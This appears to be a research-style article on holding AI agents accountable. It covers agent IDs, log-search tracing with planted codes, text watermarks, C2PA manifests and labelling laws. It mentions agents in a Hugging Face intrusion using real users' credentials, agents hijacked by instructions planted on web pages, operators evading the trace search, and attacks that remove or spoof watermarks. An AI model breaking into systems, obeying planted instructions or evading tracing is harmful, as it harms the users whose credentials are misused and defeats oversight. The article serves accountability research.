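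People could also lend their IDs or use them on someone else's behalf, which Chan and colleagues compare to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. They expect people to hesitate before lending an ID because the borrower could do lasting damage to its reputation. That risk is a reasonable deterrent for an agent that has built up a good record over a year, but a weak one for a chat session the lender was about to close anyway, unless the damage follows the lender's account.

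Forgery is more dangerous, because an attacker's agent could send spam or break into computers under an innocent person's ID. The accused person may lack the money and technical knowledge to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues want everyone who can see an ID to learn when it has been compromised, and argue that an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

This could easily have happened in the Hugging Face case, where the agents used real users' credentials. An investigator who trusted the account names would have suspected people who had only left a password-like token in public. A genuine ID can also mislead. If an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions on a web page, the ID correctly leads to a user who did nothing wrong. The deployer's logs may show where the instructions came from and so help clear the user.

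### Tracing an agent without an ID

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that works even if agents don't identify themselves. Many agents send what they read to a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which logs the text under a customer's account. If investigators can get something distinctive into that text, the company can search its logs for it.

Suppose a scam agent is exchanging messages with a victim. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, takes over the victim's side of the conversation and mentions a made-up reference code. It notes the time and asks model vendors to search their logs for the code in a narrow window around that time. A vendor that finds the code can warn the customer, suspend the account, or hand over details through the proper legal process. In the tests, this search recovered every code that reached the model.

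An exact code can be lost before then, since a voice agent may mishear it and a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising the page. To handle these cases, and operators who try to avoid being traced, Chocron and colleagues use broader features of the content, such as a caller's mood or the way a web page is organised. Each feature is common, but a particular combination at a given time is much rarer. In the conversation tests, the investigators draw a few features at random from a list of 30 and keep the choice secret from the agent's operator. The vendor then uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of them.

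The table gives the results when the investigators planted five features. The vendor counted a match when it found at least three of them in a conversation, or at least four in the other two settings. The last column is the false-match rate multiplied by 10,000.

| Setting | Marked items found | False matches among unmarked items | Expected false matches per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
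| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

These false matches matter because the vendor is looking for one session among many. If 10,000 conversations are active during the search window, the vendor should expect about 150 false matches. Even when the search finds the scammer's session, fewer than 1% of the accounts on the list belong to the scammer. The vendor can't suspend them all, but it can rank them and have staff review them.

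Planting nine features and requiring at least six for a match lowered the false-match rate in conversations to 0.20%, or about 20 candidates per 10,000, but the search found only 79% of the marked conversations. Investigators could also repeat the test with new features. If false matches were independent, two rounds with a 1.5% false-match rate would leave only two or three innocent candidates per 10,000. False matches probably aren't fully independent, though, because a conversation that happens to contain many of the listed features is likely to match again.

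The error rates in real use could be quite different. The conversations were synthetic, and the figure for hacking exercises comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so a single false match changes the rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Operators who try to evade the search can make it less successful, in some settings sharply so, though this often makes their agents work less well.

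Unlike an ID, this method can't help a bank decide whether to accept a payment, and it works only while investigators can still show the agent something. It also lets a vendor search the sessions of everyone who was active at the time, although outsiders don't see unrelated sessions. Its advantage is that websites and users don't have to adopt anything in advance. People who run models on their own computers escape it, as they can escape IDs.

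Chocron and colleagues illustrate the gap they want to close with the Hugging Face intrusion. While the agents were inside its systems, Hugging Face could have left a file with a unique name where they would read it, then asked the main vendors to search their logs for that name. OpenAI would have found it only if it had searched the logs of its internal research models as well as those of its customers.

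The method could work for something as brief as the Philadelphia tip. Many web forms show a reference number after submission. If an agent reads that page, the vendor's logs and the site owner's records will both contain the number. The police would still need some reason to suspect that an AI system had sent the tip.

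## How IDs differ from watermarks and content provenance

A watermark or provenance record describes a piece of content, for example by showing that an AI system made an image, while an AI ID describes the instance that acted. If one chat session produces two images, each can have its own provenance record, but both should lead to the same ID. An agent that only makes payments can also have an ID, even though it produces no content to watermark.

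Chan and colleagues list watermarks and the file-signing standard C2PA among existing systems that resemble AI IDs. In their account, a watermark indicates that content came from AI but gives no information about the particular system, while a C2PA claim can refer to an ID but is not itself an ID. Deployers could combine the methods by putting an instance's ID in the watermark and metadata of the text, images and video it produces. People who later found the content could look up the instance that produced it.

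### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at most points several tokens would fit. A text watermark influences which of them the model picks. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then making the green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change at every step, so a reader is unlikely to notice a pattern.

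Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about *T*/2 green ones. The detector calculates how many standard deviations the actual count, *G*, is above that:

`z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)`

In a 200-token paragraph, the expected number of green tokens is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7. If the detector finds 140, *z* is about 5.7, and a count that high would occur by chance less than once in ten million paragraphs.

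This test gives only a yes or no. To carry an ID, the watermark also has to encode a message, for instance by favouring green tokens for a 1 and red tokens for a 0. It takes 30 bits to tell a billion instances apart, which leaves fewer than seven tokens per bit in a 200-token paragraph. If the model picks the favoured colour 70% of the time, as in the example above, a majority vote over seven tokens gets about one bit in eight wrong. With 50 tokens per bit, the error rate falls to about 0.2%, but the text has to be 1,500 tokens long. Error-correcting codes can do better, but a short email still has little room for an identifier. A deployer could instead use the same watermark for all its instances, but that would identify only the deployer.

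### What a C2PA record can contain

C2PA puts its information in a record that accompanies the file. *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), C2PA's guide to version 2.4 of the standard, describes how software creates and checks this record. The software that makes a file writes a set of assertions, such as when it created the file and with what tool. One assertion contains a hash of the file's content. The software then lists the assertions in a claim and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature together are called a manifest. A viewer's software can check the signature and recompute the hash, which will no longer match if anyone has changed the content.

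The table shows what a manifest can record about the AI tool that made a file.

| Field | Contents | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| `softwareAgent` | Name and version of the tool | System |
| `digitalSourceType` | Whether AI made all or part of the content | Type of origin |
| `modelName`, `modelIdentifier` | Name of the model and a unique reference to it | Model |
| `humanOversightLevel` | How much a person was involved | Way of working |
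| `inputTo` ingredients | Prompt, reference images, random seed and other settings | Inputs |
| Custom fields | Anything the developer adds | Whatever the developer chooses |

None of the standard fields in the guide identifies an instance. Each manifest has its own identifier, so ten images from one session would have ten different identifiers. The inputs come closer to identifying an instance, since a prompt and a random seed can reveal a lot about what happened in a session. But two sessions could use the same prompt, and the guide warns that prompts may contain personal information.

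A developer could use a custom field for an instance identifier. The guide's example, `com.fabrikam.assetId`, names a file, and a deployer could similarly add `com.tripbot.instanceId` with the value `tripbot-4:8c1e`. The signature would then cover the identifier along with the rest of the manifest. However, a newspaper's software couldn't interpret the field or determine where to look up the ID unless developers agreed on a common format.

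C2PA also has links that resemble an ID's ancestor links, but they connect files rather than agents. If one agent makes a picture and another edits it, the edited picture's manifest can list the original as its parent. That link doesn't show whether the first agent created the second. Two agents with a common ancestor may also produce unrelated files.

A manifest's contents are fixed when the software signs it, but a deployer can keep updating an ID's incident records. If the manifest linked to the ID, someone who checked the picture a month later could learn that the instance turned out to be running a fraud.

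### One image from creation to repost

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a realistic picture of a flooded hotel room, then posts it as a real photo to get a refund. The agent's software adds an invisible watermark and a C2PA manifest that links to the agent's ID. The table shows what happens when the picture passes through a platform that removes metadata.

| Step | Watermark | C2PA manifest | Link to the ID |
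|---|---|---|---|
| The agent creates the image | Present | Valid | Works |
| The traveller uploads it | Probably readable after compression | Gone | Gone, unless the watermark also contains it |
| Another user takes a screenshot | May survive, because the screenshot copies the visible pixels | Gone | Depends on the watermark |
| That user crops and reposts it | Less likely to survive after more editing | Gone, or replaced by one for the new file | Depends on the watermark |

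If the platform compresses the uploaded picture but keeps the old manifest, the picture won't match the manifest's hash. The platform can instead create a new manifest that describes the change and lists the original as the parent. The ID link would then remain available through the original manifest.

A screenshot is harder to deal with because it creates a new file, and the phone or computer normally doesn't detect that the picture on its screen had a manifest. The C2PA technical specification (2026) therefore includes soft bindings, which use a watermark or a fingerprint (a compact description of how the content looks) to find a manifest stored elsewhere. If the deployer has stored the manifest in a searchable database, a surviving watermark can lead to the manifest and then to the ID. The watermark only has to hold a short reference.

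If a picture loses the marks that carry its ID, the ID still exists on the deployer's server, but nobody can find it from the picture. An investigator who suspects a particular deployer could ask it to compare the picture with a log of its outputs, which might identify the session if the deployer kept the log.

### How well marks survive

Chan and colleagues were unsure whether an ID in a watermark or metadata would survive a user's attempt to remove it. One source of their doubt was *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023). It proved that an attacker can remove any watermark of a certain strong kind if they can make small random changes and tell whether quality has suffered. The attacker keeps making changes that preserve quality until the watermark is gone. The proof didn't show how easily people could do this in practice.

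Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) describes an attack on image watermarks that works without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking scheme. After the attack, even the most resistant scheme tested detected at most 43% of marked images. An investigator could still get a useful match from a picture whose user hadn't tried to remove the watermark, but a missing watermark is poor evidence that a picture is real.

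Ordinary file processing can also break some marks. Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's AI labelling law, acknowledged that some marking methods couldn't yet withstand file compression, added noise, file conversion or spoofing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 1000* (June 2026). This is a legislator's summary, not a test of particular products, but Becker had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of methods the law depends on.

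Platforms are often the main obstacle for metadata. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real. The test shows that a correct label attached at creation may never reach the viewer, though one video isn't enough to establish how often platforms fail.

Some researchers also doubt whether people should rely on C2PA records that survive. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which summarises a technical study of the standard, recommends against using C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. If that assessment is right, investigators could treat an ID in a C2PA manifest as a lead, but they would need other evidence before accusing the user.

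Spoofing is especially dangerous if a watermark contains an instance ID, because an attacker who copies the watermark onto another picture can make an innocent user's session appear responsible for it. A C2PA signature protects against simple copying because it is tied to the hash of one file. It would therefore be safer to use the watermark to find a signed manifest and then compare the stored original with the suspicious picture.

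### A payment has no picture to mark

Now suppose the same agent asks a bank to pay a hotel deposit. Its request might look like this:

`{"payee": "Hotel Tejo", "amount": 412.50, "currency": "EUR"}`

A text watermark needs several acceptable tokens to choose from, and an AI agent's request to a bank for €413.70 offers almost none. The agent can't change the amount to use tokens on the watermark's "green list", the ones it favors. A C2PA manifest could accompany the request in a separate file, but its standard fields mainly describe how content was made. The bank wants information about the agent itself, which an AI ID provides.

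Chan and colleagues point out that requests to services are text, so the deployer can include the identifier and links to its attributes in a request and sign them together with the payment details.

Removing an agent's ID can also block a transaction, since a bank that requires IDs can refuse a payment without one if it knows that an agent is making the request. A user who wants to deceive people loses nothing by stripping a picture's metadata, because they can still see and share the picture. Payment requests also normally go straight from one program to another, which avoids the screenshots and reposts that separate a picture from its manifest.

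The payment ID is also better for privacy. It goes to the bank and perhaps the hotel, whereas an ID attached to a public picture goes to anyone who downloads it, so deployers have a good reason to put less information in the picture's ID or to let only investigators open the link.

### What labelling laws require

Laws in the EU, California and China now require providers to embed information in AI-generated content, but they differ in what that information must identify.

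| Law | In force | Content covered | What the embedded information identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones | Audio, images, video and text | Nothing specific; it shows that AI generated or altered the content |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026; amended on 30 September 2026 | Images, video and audio | The provider, the system and its version, plus a "unique identifier" |
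| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | The provider and the piece of content |

The EU dates come from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a law firm's summary of changes to the AI Act. The later date gave systems already on the market four extra months. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, companies that follow the code use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and can add fingerprinting or logging. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata, though the code doesn't name it.

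The code also recommends including other metadata if it contains no personal or commercial data, according to the law firm PLMJ. This metadata could include an instance identifier. But an identifier that the deployer can link to a user's account might count as personal data, so the recommendation might not cover it.

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require providers to put their name or identifying code in the file's metadata, along with a number for the content. The number can distinguish two pictures from the same session, but it identifies the AI instance that made a picture only if the provider's records link the number to that instance.

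California's rules leave the most room for AI IDs. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the hidden disclosure must contain the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The provider can embed this information directly or link to it on a permanent website. Before the September amendment, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* didn't specify what the identifier had to identify, and Morrison Foerster lists the identifier requirement among those the amendment left unchanged. The obvious way to comply is to give each file a number. A provider could add an instance identifier or make the file number lead to one, but the law doesn't clearly require either.

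Providers must also offer the public a free tool that reads these disclosures. The original law prohibited the tool from revealing system information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user, a rule that would probably have covered many instance identifiers. The amended law instead prohibits the tool from revealing anyone's personal information without their consent.

A 2025 California law will soon address the upload step too, by requiring large platforms to keep standard provenance data and let users see it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). The platform rules start on 1 January, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office. From then on, the picture of the flooded room should keep its manifest when the traveller uploads it to a large platform, though a screenshot of the picture still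 won't include the manifest.
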